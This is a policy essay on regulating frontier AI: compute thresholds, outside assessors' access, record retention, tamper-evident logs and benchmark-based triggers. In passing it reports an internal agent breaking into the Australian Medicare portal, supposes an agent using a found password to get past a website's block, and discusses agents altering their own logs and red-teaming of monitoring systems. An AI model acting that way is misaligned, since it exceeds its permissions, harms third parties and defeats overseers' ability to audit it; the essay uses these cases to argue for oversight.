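A company-based trigger also has gaps. If efficiency keeps improving, a company spending well below $1 billion a year could train a model that only the largest companies could have afforded a few years earlier. The sample wording relies on a long definition of advanced AI research, including models whose reasoning is comparable to a typical person's, and lawyers could argue about that definition for at least as long as they could about failed training runs. And the regulator can't tell from a company's $1 billion annual spending when the next important model is coming.

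A law can use both company-level and model-level triggers. The state laws already do this in part, since training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations can subject a company to duties that apply to its wider conduct. A better version would cover companies that spend enough on research, even if none of their models crosses the compute threshold, and require a separate notice for each model that does.

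### What the number should trigger

How much an outdated threshold matters depends on what the developer has to do when a model crosses it. An unnecessary short notice takes the developer a few hours and gives the regulator another form to read. A full programme of evaluations, risk mitigation and security can take months of unnecessary work, and the regulator has to check the results.

Kumar and Manning's median forecast implies about 135 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP between April 2025 and the end of 2028, or roughly three a month. The AI Office could read that many notices, but it would struggle to examine that many sets of evaluations in any depth, because its enforcement team reportedly had 36 people when its powers began in August 2026.

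It therefore makes sense to set the threshold for a notice low and leave it unchanged for some time. Growth at the frontier then produces more paperwork but does no other harm. Improving efficiency is a more serious problem because it lets capable models fall below the threshold. Setting the threshold at a tenth of the level that worries the regulator allows for about two years of efficiency improving threefold a year, or one year at Ho's faster rate.

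Regulators should have better evidence than a count of operations before imposing heavy duties. The EU's rebuttable presumption partly addresses this by letting a provider offer evidence about its particular model, but Article 52 allows a provider to succeed only "exceptionally". That made sense when few models had passed 10²⁵ and most of them were near the frontier. Now that the largest known run is 50 times above the threshold, ordinary models will make up a growing share of those it covers and could become the majority. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, which alters specified details of an EU law without a new legislative process, but raising it would also end automatic notice of models between the old and new thresholds.

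Two thresholds would avoid that trade-off. The Commission could keep 10²⁵ for notices and presume systemic risk only above a higher figure. It could still designate individual models between the two. Its AI Office already treats contact with providers as a first step, and the Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" that began before it could impose fines. The office learns from a notice which provider to talk to and when, even if the model later proves unremarkable.

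The American states could make the opposite change. They already have a compute threshold, and a developer approaching it knows roughly how much compute it will use. A one-page notice before training would give California's officials time to prepare for a model they might otherwise first hear about in the transparency report published at its release.

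## Access for outside assessors

Officials learn from a notice before training that a model is coming, but most of what they learn afterwards comes from the developer. Third-party access, the right of an assessor outside the company to examine its models or records or question its staff, lets someone else check that information. A law can fix this right and leave the method of assessment open. If a statute gave an assessor 20 working days with each new model before release, the assessor could spend them on hacking tests one year and on a newly discovered danger the next, without an amendment. A statute that listed the tests would need amending when they went out of date.

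Assessors with this kind of access find problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, describes two examples from 2026 in its *Updates*. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and an employee of Redwood Research found more in a three-week exercise at OpenAI. No legislature could have written a test in advance for weaknesses that the companies themselves had missed.

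### What an access rule has to settle

A rule on access for outside assessors has to specify several terms of that access. If it simply required "access", a developer could comply either by letting an assessor question a finished model through the same interface as its customers or by giving the assessor a desk and a company laptop.

| Term | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The company, from anyone willing | The regulator, or the company from an approved list |
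| Who pays | The company, under a contract it need not renew | The company, through a fee that the regulator collects |
| Which models | Released models with their safeguards on | Unreleased and internal models too, with safeguards off |
| Which records and staff | Those the company selects | Those the assessor asks for |
| When | After release | Before release, and during internal use |
| For how long | One review | A fixed term that the company cannot cut short |
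| What the assessor may publish | Whatever the company approves | All conclusions, with redactions only on listed grounds |

Letting companies pay their own assessors has caused serious trouble in other industries. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, and approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the lead partner on each audit to be replaced after five years. Both are fixed rules, but neither specifies how to examine accounts.

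Developers have gradually given assessors more access. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. By early 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies were also sharing their most capable internal models and those models' raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

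Most of the terms in the table concern how the company and the assessor deal with each other, so they should last. The list of what an assessor may see is more likely to need revision. Chains of thought are useful evidence now, but a statute that mentioned nothing else would lose much of its value if developers began building models that don't reason in readable text. A safer statute would grant access to whatever the assessor reasonably needs and name today's most useful items as a minimum.

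The timing of access also needs care. METR designed its risk report to cover whole companies at intervals, not each release. That makes sense because a model can do damage before anyone outside the company can use it, as OpenAI's internal agent did when it broke into the Australian Medicare portal.

### Four levels of assurance

The access an assessor needs depends on how much confidence the result has to support. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four "AI Assurance Levels". At the first level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole organisation. At the fourth, they can rule out significant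 deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second, as a near-term goal, for the most advanced developers. They think the third and fourth are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Auditors therefore couldn't currently meet a legal requirement to rule out deception.

Under the proposal, auditors' access at each level would grow with the scope of the audit. It can include the internal workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. Auditors would define their own measures and criteria, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. In effect, the proposal would prescribe the auditor's independence and let the auditor choose the tests.

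An audit can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on, and to lapse when an important one no longer holds. They recommend periodic reviews of slow-moving matters, such as governance, and further reviews after a major release or a serious incident. A yearly audit alone is better suited to checking a company's management structure than its latest model.

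A statute could require a particular assurance level and let a specialist body revise what that level involves. The proposal includes such a body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Several contributors worked for organisations that assess AI developers, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties well, but their employers could gain work and influence from an audit requirement.

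### Compulsory access in Europe and the United States

The European Commission has the strongest legal right of access. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate general-purpose models, either to check compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. It can demand access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluations. The Article doesn't prescribe a test, so the power should remain usable as models change.

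Staffing limits how often the Commission can use its power to demand access to models. Its enforcement team reportedly has 36 people, about one for each of the 33 models that Epoch AI counted above the EU's compute threshold. Britain's nuclear regulator has about 17 people for each licensed site. The comparison is rough because nuclear sites need physical inspections, but a team of 36 could still examine only a few models in depth. The dispute over the Act's exemption for research also makes it unclear whether the Commission can demand access to an unreleased model.

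The EU Code applies to more models but leaves more decisions to the company. Besides doing their own testing, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk. They can skip the independent testing if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early and find nobody qualified. The Code's example of an adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The company picks the evaluators and must give them adequate access, information, time and computing power.

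After release, signatories also give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, though the delay may be longer if publication would materially increase the risk. That exception matters for flaws that nobody yet knows how to fix. The limit sets a deadline for the company's objections without affecting what the evaluators test.

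California came close to requiring audits. The vetoed SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and give the auditor access to unredacted material. The developer would have published a redacted report and given the state's attorney general the full version on request. SB 53 dropped the audits. It requires a large developer to disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it appears to allow a developer to use none if it discloses that.

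Illinois has restored a yearly independent audit, but only from 2028, and its auditors will not judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. New York has no audit requirement. Until 2028, none of the three state laws gives an outside assessor a routine right to examine a frontier model. Even an audit limited to compliance is worth having, because it would otherwise be hard to detect when a company breaks its own promises.

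### Access by invitation

Most of the deep access that American assessors had in 2026 came from agreements with the companies. The White House also obtained a set of voluntary pledges, the Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September.

| Arrangement | Assessors | What they examine | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Six METR employees | Models and safety practices, with access similar to an employee's | METR publishes; Anthropic can require redactions |
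| OpenAI, November 2026 | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Subjects agreed with each organisation | Assessors publish; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | An external auditor or evaluator for each company | Whether the company's safety controls work | Auditors report to an independent committee of the board |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It gives METR's team office space, company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company cannot veto the team's published conclusions, which Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) presents as the main point of the arrangement.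 Anthropic also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, but gives them less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4 and lets outside testers use their own methods. The four new arrangements go further by placing assessors inside the company. Each organisation works within an agreed scope, as OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). An assessor who finds a problem outside that scope may need OpenAI's permission to pursue it. This is less of a difficulty for an assessor with a general right to ask questions.

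The Accord covers more companies in less detail. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The Accord creates no legal requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly.

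In December the signatories agreed to hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Reuters, in the Jerusalem Post). Companies therefore have to hire their auditors at least a month before the deadline for the standards an audit would apply. The auditors might help improve those standards, but they might also end up checking whatever the company has decided to write.

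Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor sees little and reports a year later. The December deadline is easy to check, but a deadline for the auditor's first report, with minimum terms of access, would be much more useful.

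### What Anthropic redacted

The first big test of Anthropic's arrangement with METR came in November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

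The terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the published assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

But readers can't check METR's reasoning where it matters most. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what it meant. Another expert might have disagreed with METR's interpretation. Readers lose less by taking the assessor's word on a simple fact, such as whether a safeguard was switched on.

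Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable safety argument, since publishing a faster way to build AI could intensify the competition that worries METR. It also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in keeping its methods from rivals. METR could describe the problem but could not overrule Anthropic, and some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed.

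Anthropic apparently had nothing redacted from an earlier METR review of one of its risk reports, although METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. So the same kind of relationship can lead to either a nearly complete publication or a heavily redacted one. The difference may have arisen because the evidence had become more valuable, in which case outsiders may see less as the risks grow.

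The law could require a company to give the regulator its whole report, while letting it propose redactions from the public version on listed grounds. The regulator would decide any disputes. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest that boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators receive full reports. SB 1047 would have done something close to this. The public wouldn't have to trust the company's judgement about its own redactions, but the regulator would need to be able to protect secrets and understand what it reads.

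### Proposals for a federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside frontier companies. He also proposed a government power to block risky training and a waiting period before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Under such a law, no single company could end the embedded evaluators' role on its own.

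David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The worry is that large companies will support rules they can afford and smaller competitors can't. This is partly justified, because hosting a permanent team of evaluators requires money and staff time, and companies that already host one would have an advantage. A revenue threshold like the one in the state laws would reduce the problem.

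Safety advocates made nearly the opposite complaint about a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress and Politico published in October. They considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026). Evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, which could put the Illinois audits in doubt. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

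If evaluators did not need a licence, a company could choose the most lenient one it could find. But licensing would require officials to decide who was competent to assess frontier AI while the methods were still changing, and they could exclude some of the few people able to do it. Legislators could begin with rules on independence, which are much easier to write, and disqualify anyone who owns shares in the company, has recently worked there or sells it other services. Anthropic already expects its evaluators to hold no equity, and Brundage and colleagues would add compulsory disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction. A licensing body could set tests of competence later.

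### Security, secrecy and a small profession

Companies worry that giving assessors access to their most valuable models will give thieves another way in. METR, one such assessor, had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

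The risk is a reason to control where assessors work. METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment, so it shouldn't need to copy a model's weights to an outside machine. A law could let a company require assessors to use its equipment when they work with its most sensitive material, as long as the restriction didn't prevent the assessment. The law shouldn't specify the security technology, because the technology will change faster than the need for security.

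Trade secrets raise a similar problem, since an assessor may learn one company's methods and then visit its competitor. METR, for example, now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security specialists they hire to attack their systems, usually relying on confidentiality agreements and limits on changing jobs. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to restrict what an assessor publishes or where it works next, but a much weaker reason to withhold evidence from it.

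The shortage of assessors is harder to solve. Placing six people at each of the Accord's six signatories would take 36, as many as the Commission's whole enforcement team. METR also advises the European AI Office under a contract, so regulators and companies draw on some of the same people. Money is less of a constraint for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

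If a law demanded more audits than qualified people could carry out, companies would get quick approvals from unqualified ones. The Code's exception for companies that can't find an evaluator avoids this, but a company could also use it as an excuse. A better approach would require audits of only the few most capable developers at first, then of more developers as the profession grows. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that assessors form consortia, so that specialists in biology or security can cover gaps in another team's knowledge.

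The strongest criticism of the voluntary arrangements is that assessors depend on the companies they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR had too few staff and too many social ties to people at AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. METR had disclosed those ties itself. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison is imperfect, because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot make them leave.

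METR is more independent financially. It runs mainly on donations and accepts no funding from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free computing from them. It also criticises them publicly. In its November review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR concluded that the company had understated how much its research was accelerating. The evidence therefore doesn't support a claim that METR simply approves what Anthropic does.

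METR needs a company's permission for access. An organisation that depends on access may soften a finding to keep it, and outsiders would find that very difficult to detect. Paying assessors through a levy wouldn't remove this pressure. A fixed term of access would remove much of it if the company could end the term early only for a serious breach, such as a leak, and only with the regulator's agreement. The assessor should also be able to report directly to the regulator at any time without the company's approval. Neither rule depends on what models can do, and a small regulator could enforce both.

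## Keeping records

Even an assessor with full access to a company can examine only the records that exist. Retention rules, which require a company to keep certain records for a set time, largely determine which records those are, often years before anyone knows how they will be useful. Retention rules may go out of date more slowly than any other fixed rule, because a log of what a model did can help an investigator answer questions nobody had thought of when it was recorded. A compute threshold, by contrast, is only as good as its authors' guess about which models would matter.

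Mistakes about retention are also harder to undo. If a law requires a useless test, the legislature can change the test and companies can run the new one on their current models, but a better law can't recover logs that the old one let companies delete after a month. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder stored only two hours of sound, and it had recorded over the event before anyone saved it. Congress passed a 25-hour requirement that May.

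### The periods in the texts

| Instrument | What companies must keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, transparency chapter | Earlier versions of a model's documentation | Until 10 years after the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Descriptions of the model's architecture, its place in larger AI systems, its evaluations and its safety measures | At least 10 years after the model goes on the market |
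| EU Code, safety chapter | Information about serious incidents | At least 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Technical and quality-management documents | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs | At least 6 months, unless other law, especially on data protection, provides otherwise |
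| California SB 53 | Whatever the company redacts from safety documents it publishes | 5 years |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Same as California | 5 years |
| UK nuclear site licence | Documents and records that the licence conditions require | 30 years, or another period that ONR approves |

The safety chapter's retention periods are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), and AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces the transparency chapter's period. The periods for high-risk systems come from Articles 18 and 19 of the AI Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. These high-risk periods won't apply before December 2027, because the EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. The duties on general-purpose models kept their original dates, as Cooley's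 *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains.

The 2026 amendment narrowed New York's retention duty but did not remove it. Under the original version, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, a developer had to keep its full safety protocol with the date of every revision. It also had to record its tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It had to keep both sets of records for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (the vetoed SB 1047) set a similar retention period for safety protocols.

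The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals those provisions. A developer now has to keep only what it redacts from the documents it publishes under the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this duty, and Gluck lists the same duty for California.

The change matters most for test results, because a company can leave a result out of a published summary without redacting it. On a plain reading, neither state's retention clause requires the company to keep that result, and a company that redacts nothing doesn't have to keep anything under either clause. New York's original text allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for breaking any duty in the section that contained the retention rules, and up to $30 million for a repeat violation. The penalty clauses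 in the amended New York text and in AGORA's copy of SB 53 don't list failure to keep records as a violation, though a large developer that promised in its own framework to keep records could still face a penalty for breaking that promise.

The nuclear period is longer because people need the records for longer. Nuclear Restoration Services, which dismantles old nuclear sites, holds the licences for 14 of the 36 sites on the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s 2026 map. Its engineers rely on records that other people made decades ago. AI models go out of use much sooner, so 30 years would be hard to justify for most of them. ONR's power to approve a different period is more worth copying, because it lets ONR shorten retention for trivial papers without amending the licence.

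### Period, classes and format

A retention rule can fix how long companies keep records, which classes of record they keep, and what format they use. The retention period should need the least revision over time, because it depends on how long problems take to surface, which has little to do with how models work.

But it matters when the period starts. Suppose a developer releases a model in January 2027 and withdraws it in January 2035. The Code's ten years would end in January 2037, and New York's original period in January 2040. The current American laws don't specify when their five years begin. If they begin when the company publishes the document, they would end in January 2032, with the model still in use. The Code's ten years also have no obvious starting point for a model used only internally, like the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal. Counting from the model's last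 use, inside or outside the company, would solve both problems.

Lists of record classes need more maintenance. Versions of a safety framework are the easiest records to name and keep. Neither state requires a company to keep an old framework available after publishing a changed one, but an investigator needs the version that applied on the day under investigation.

For evaluation results, New York's original wording ("sufficient detail for third parties to replicate" a test) was better than a list of tests because it still applies when the tests change. Repeating a test also requires the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 810 gigabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Cost is a minor obstacle to keeping a copy, but each extra copy of the weights must be protected from theft.

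The Code is weaker on the raw material. In its report to the AI Office, a signatory includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model does something strange in 1% of runs, the chance that five samples contain an example is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%.

The signatory must supply more samples if the AI Office asks. But the ten-year rule covers a "detailed description" of the evaluations, including their results, so a company could reasonably conclude that it may delete the full transcripts. The strange behaviour might not attract attention until after they are deleted.

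Training decisions are the hardest class of records to define. Signatories keep track of "key decisions" in their risk assessment and mitigation, but the Code sets no period for this, and each company judges which decisions are key. Nobody can list in advance the choices that will later look important. A rule could instead require whoever authorises a large training run or a release to sign a dated note of the reasons at the time of approval. Companies will probably still be approving training runs and releases long after current training methods have gone.

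None of the rules in the table specifically requires a frontier developer to keep logs of what its agents do. The closest is the European Commission's *Article 12*, which requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the logs must include at least the times of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The general requirement to record events would fit an agent quite well, but this list might not, because an agent may consult no reference database and have nobody checking its work.

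Format requirements go out of date fastest. From 1997, American stockbrokers who kept electronic records had to use storage that nobody could overwrite or erase, a rule written with optical discs in mind. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission also allowed systems that log every change so that the original can be recreated, an option that suits modern databases. The retention periods, mostly three or six years, stayed the same. EU rules leave format largely open. The Code's documentation form is optional, and AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, puts its advice on records in a non-binding guide that it updates as technical standards develop. A statute need only require that investigators can read and search the records for the whole retention period, and that each entry has a reliable timestamp.

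### An agent on someone else's website

Suppose that in March 2027 a developer's internal agent is collecting prices from public websites, and one site blocks it. The agent finds an administrator's password in a public file, logs in, and changes a setting to get the data. A year later, the site's owner notices and asks the developer what happened. A list of documents to keep, drawn up in 2023 when lawmakers were mostly thinking about chatbots, might have covered the safety framework, the model card, the evaluation results and a description of the training data.

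| Question in March 2028 | Record that would answer it | On the 2023-style list? |
|---|---|---|
| Was it this developer's agent? | Outgoing connections with times, to compare with the website's own log | No |
| Which model was it, with which safeguards? | Model version, settings and active safeguards for that run | Only a general description of the model |
| What was its task? | Instructions from staff or from another agent | No |
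| What did it do? | Every command, page request and reply, in order | No |
| Why did it ignore the refusal? | Any reasoning it wrote out, and its messages to other agents | No |
| Who gave it internet access? | Permissions and approvals | No |
| Did the company know earlier? | Monitoring alerts and what staff did about them | No |
| Had tests shown this tendency? | Evaluation results and transcripts | Results, but probably not transcripts |

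An investigator could learn from the listed documents how the model had behaved in tests and what the company had promised, but almost nothing about the day in question. The list would have been reasonable in 2023, because few models then used software for long without supervision.

The Code's incident file comes much closer, because it includes the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed or that the model got around. But a company starts the file only when it learns of the incident. If it had already deleted the agent's logs after six months, it would have little to put in the file it must keep for five years.

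A rule would have stayed useful if it had required the developer to keep enough records to reconstruct what a model did, on whose instructions and with what access, whenever the model could act on systems outside the developer's control. Such a rule states the purpose of the records and leaves the developer to work out which ones are needed.

Companies have to keep these logs for longer than it takes to discover and investigate an incident. OpenAI's security team is known to have documented the Medicare breach 54 days after it happened, so deleting logs after 30 days could have erased the evidence. Six months might also be too short, because logs from July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face hack, would expire in January 2027, about when the European Commission may open its formal cases. Companies normally have to stop deleting evidence once they expect legal proceedings, but that helps only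 if they learn of the incident while the evidence still exists.

### Storage, privacy and silence

Agents produce a great many logs, but text is cheap to store. Suppose a developer's agents complete a billion runs a year and each leaves one megabyte of text, or 1,000 terabytes in all. Cloud companies charge roughly $1 a month to archive a terabyte of data that customers rarely open. Keeping five years of logs would therefore cost about

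5,000 terabytes × $1 × 12 months = $60,000 a year.

Screenshots could make the logs 100 times larger and raise the bill to $6 million. That is a significant expense, but companies with revenue above $500 million could afford it. Searching and protecting the logs would probably cost more than storing them. A regulator could reduce the burden by requiring companies to keep all logs for one year, and to keep them longer only for runs that changed something on an outside system or set off an alarm.

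Privacy is a stronger objection, because an agent that books a medical appointment or sorts someone's email leaves a log full of personal information. In May 2025, in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy commitments. A rule requiring long retention of every customer's agent logs would make the same conflict permanent.

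EU data protection law lets an organisation keep personal data only for as long as its purpose requires. It also lets the organisation keep records that another law requires, even if the person concerned asks for their deletion. A voluntary code creates no legal obligation, so a company that kept customers' logs for years because of the Code would need a different justification. This is a good reason to set the retention period in legislation, along with a deadline for deleting the logs.

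Legislators could also require long retention for internal agents first. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened during companies' own tests or research, where logs contain little or no customer data, so keeping those logs for a long time poses little risk to customers' privacy. Some risk remains, because the log of a break-in may include whatever the agent took. The company could restrict access to that material and keep only the list of actions readily available, or it could replace the material with a hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An investigator could use the hash to check whether another copy of the file is genuine, but not to read what the agent saw.

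Stored records are also a target for theft. Evaluation transcripts may contain dangerous biological information, and unredacted safety documents contain material a company thought too sensitive to publish. SB 53 requires the company to keep that material but sets no security standard for it. A shorter retention period reduces the risk of theft, which is another reason to set different periods for different classes of records.

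Staff who know that a regulator may read their notes in eight years may phone each other instead of writing, or copy in a lawyer so that legal privilege protects the discussion. I expect this objection to outlast the others, and it is hard to answer by setting a retention period.

A longer retention period makes this worse. The remedy is to require developers to create certain records, such as the signed note of reasons for a release, and to rely on automatic logs where possible, since nobody has to decide whether to write them. A penalty for failing to keep records, which California and New York both lack, would also help.

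### Logs that a model cannot change

Retention rules are usually designed to protect records from careless or dishonest employees. An agent with access to a company's computers could also alter or delete the log of its own actions. The Code's definition of "insider threats" covers this kind of threat, since it includes hostile operations by AI models. Its transparency chapter calls for companies to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations", but that applies to documents about a model, not to logs of what its agents do.

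Businesses have long separated the person who makes payments from the person who keeps the accounts. The equivalent rule for AI is that no system should be able to change or delete the records of its own actions, either directly or through another system it controls. The logs would go to separate storage that accepts new entries but no edits, managed by administrators who don't run the agents. This rule should last because it specifies who controls the records but not which storage technology to use.

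The company may also want to change an embarrassing log, so someone outside the company should be able to detect changes. Each entry can include a hash of the entry before it, so altering one entry breaks the match with every later one. If the company sends the latest hash to the regulator every day, it can't rewrite earlier entries without leaving a mismatch. The regulator receives one line of characters a day and none of the users' data.

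A hash can show that a log is missing but can't restore it, so the most important records need a second copy with an independent custodian. That copy would also survive the company's closure. The AI Act requires member states to provide for this when the provider of a high-risk system goes bankrupt, but SB 53 has no equivalent. Even a complete and unaltered log may be false if an agent controlled the computer that wrote it. Investigators would then have to compare it with records from equipment the agent could not reach, such as the company's network hardware or the victim's own servers.

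## Evaluation methods, benchmark scores and technical safeguards

An assessor with full access and complete records still has to decide how to test the model. Legislators may want to make that decision themselves, by attaching duties to a benchmark score or requiring every developer to use a particular safeguard. Either rule would be tied to the technology at the time of drafting, even if it looked as firm as a 72-hour deadline. In 2026, one benchmark went from almost impossible for AI models to almost solved in six months.

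### ARC-AGI-3 from March to November

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple, unfamiliar games from ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation. Players get no instructions, so they must work out the rules and the goal as they go. Humans can solve every game. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the leading AI models scored under 1%. By 3 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on one setup and 99.9% on another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup. It reached 100% only on an adapted setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*.

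A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The adapted harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The standard score is better for comparing different companies' models, but the adapted score is probably a better guide to what a model can do in a product built around it.

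If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that reached one of the two November scores, the setup would have determined whether the law covered OpenAI's models.

| Score in the law | Setup in the law | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.2 Astra (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.3% | Standard | Not covered (62.7%) | Covered, exactly at the limit |
| 70.3% | Adapted | Covered (99.9%) | Covered (100%) |
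| 70.3% | Not named | Depends on who chooses the setup | Covered |
| 100% | Standard | Not covered | Not covered (70.3%) |
| 100% | Adapted | Not covered, by 0.1 points | Covered |
| 100% | Not named | Not covered | Depends on who chooses the setup |

If the law didn't name a setup, OpenAI could have cited one ARC Prize result in September to argue that its model was well below 70.3%, while a regulator could have cited another to argue that it was far above. Naming the setup would have settled that argument, but the standard harness may not suit the way next year's models store their reasoning. The law would also need to specify a scoring version, because ARC Prize revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

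A limit at 100% is also flawed because no model can score higher. Once several models solve every game, the benchmark can't distinguish the weakest of them from a far more capable one.

The lower limit, 70.3%, might have imposed a frontier developer's duties on the wrong developers, such as a team that had built a good puzzle solver. Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and all the winning entries are open source and run offline. Competition scores may not be strictly comparable with those of commercial models. The benchmark's games test how quickly a system learns something new, which is only loosely related to whether it could help somebody attack a power grid.

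Older benchmarks became outdated in the same way, but more slowly. When MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, appeared in 2020, the best language model scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025, after which AI companies stopped reporting their scores, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. If a law had set a limit at 95%, no model would have reached it legitimately.

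### Effort, recognition and practice

Benchmark scores can be unreliable even before saturation, the point at which they bunch up near the maximum. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 also varied with its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning a model does before it acts. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium effort and 62.7% at maximum. A tester who stopped at medium effort would have recorded a score more than a third below its maximum-effort score.

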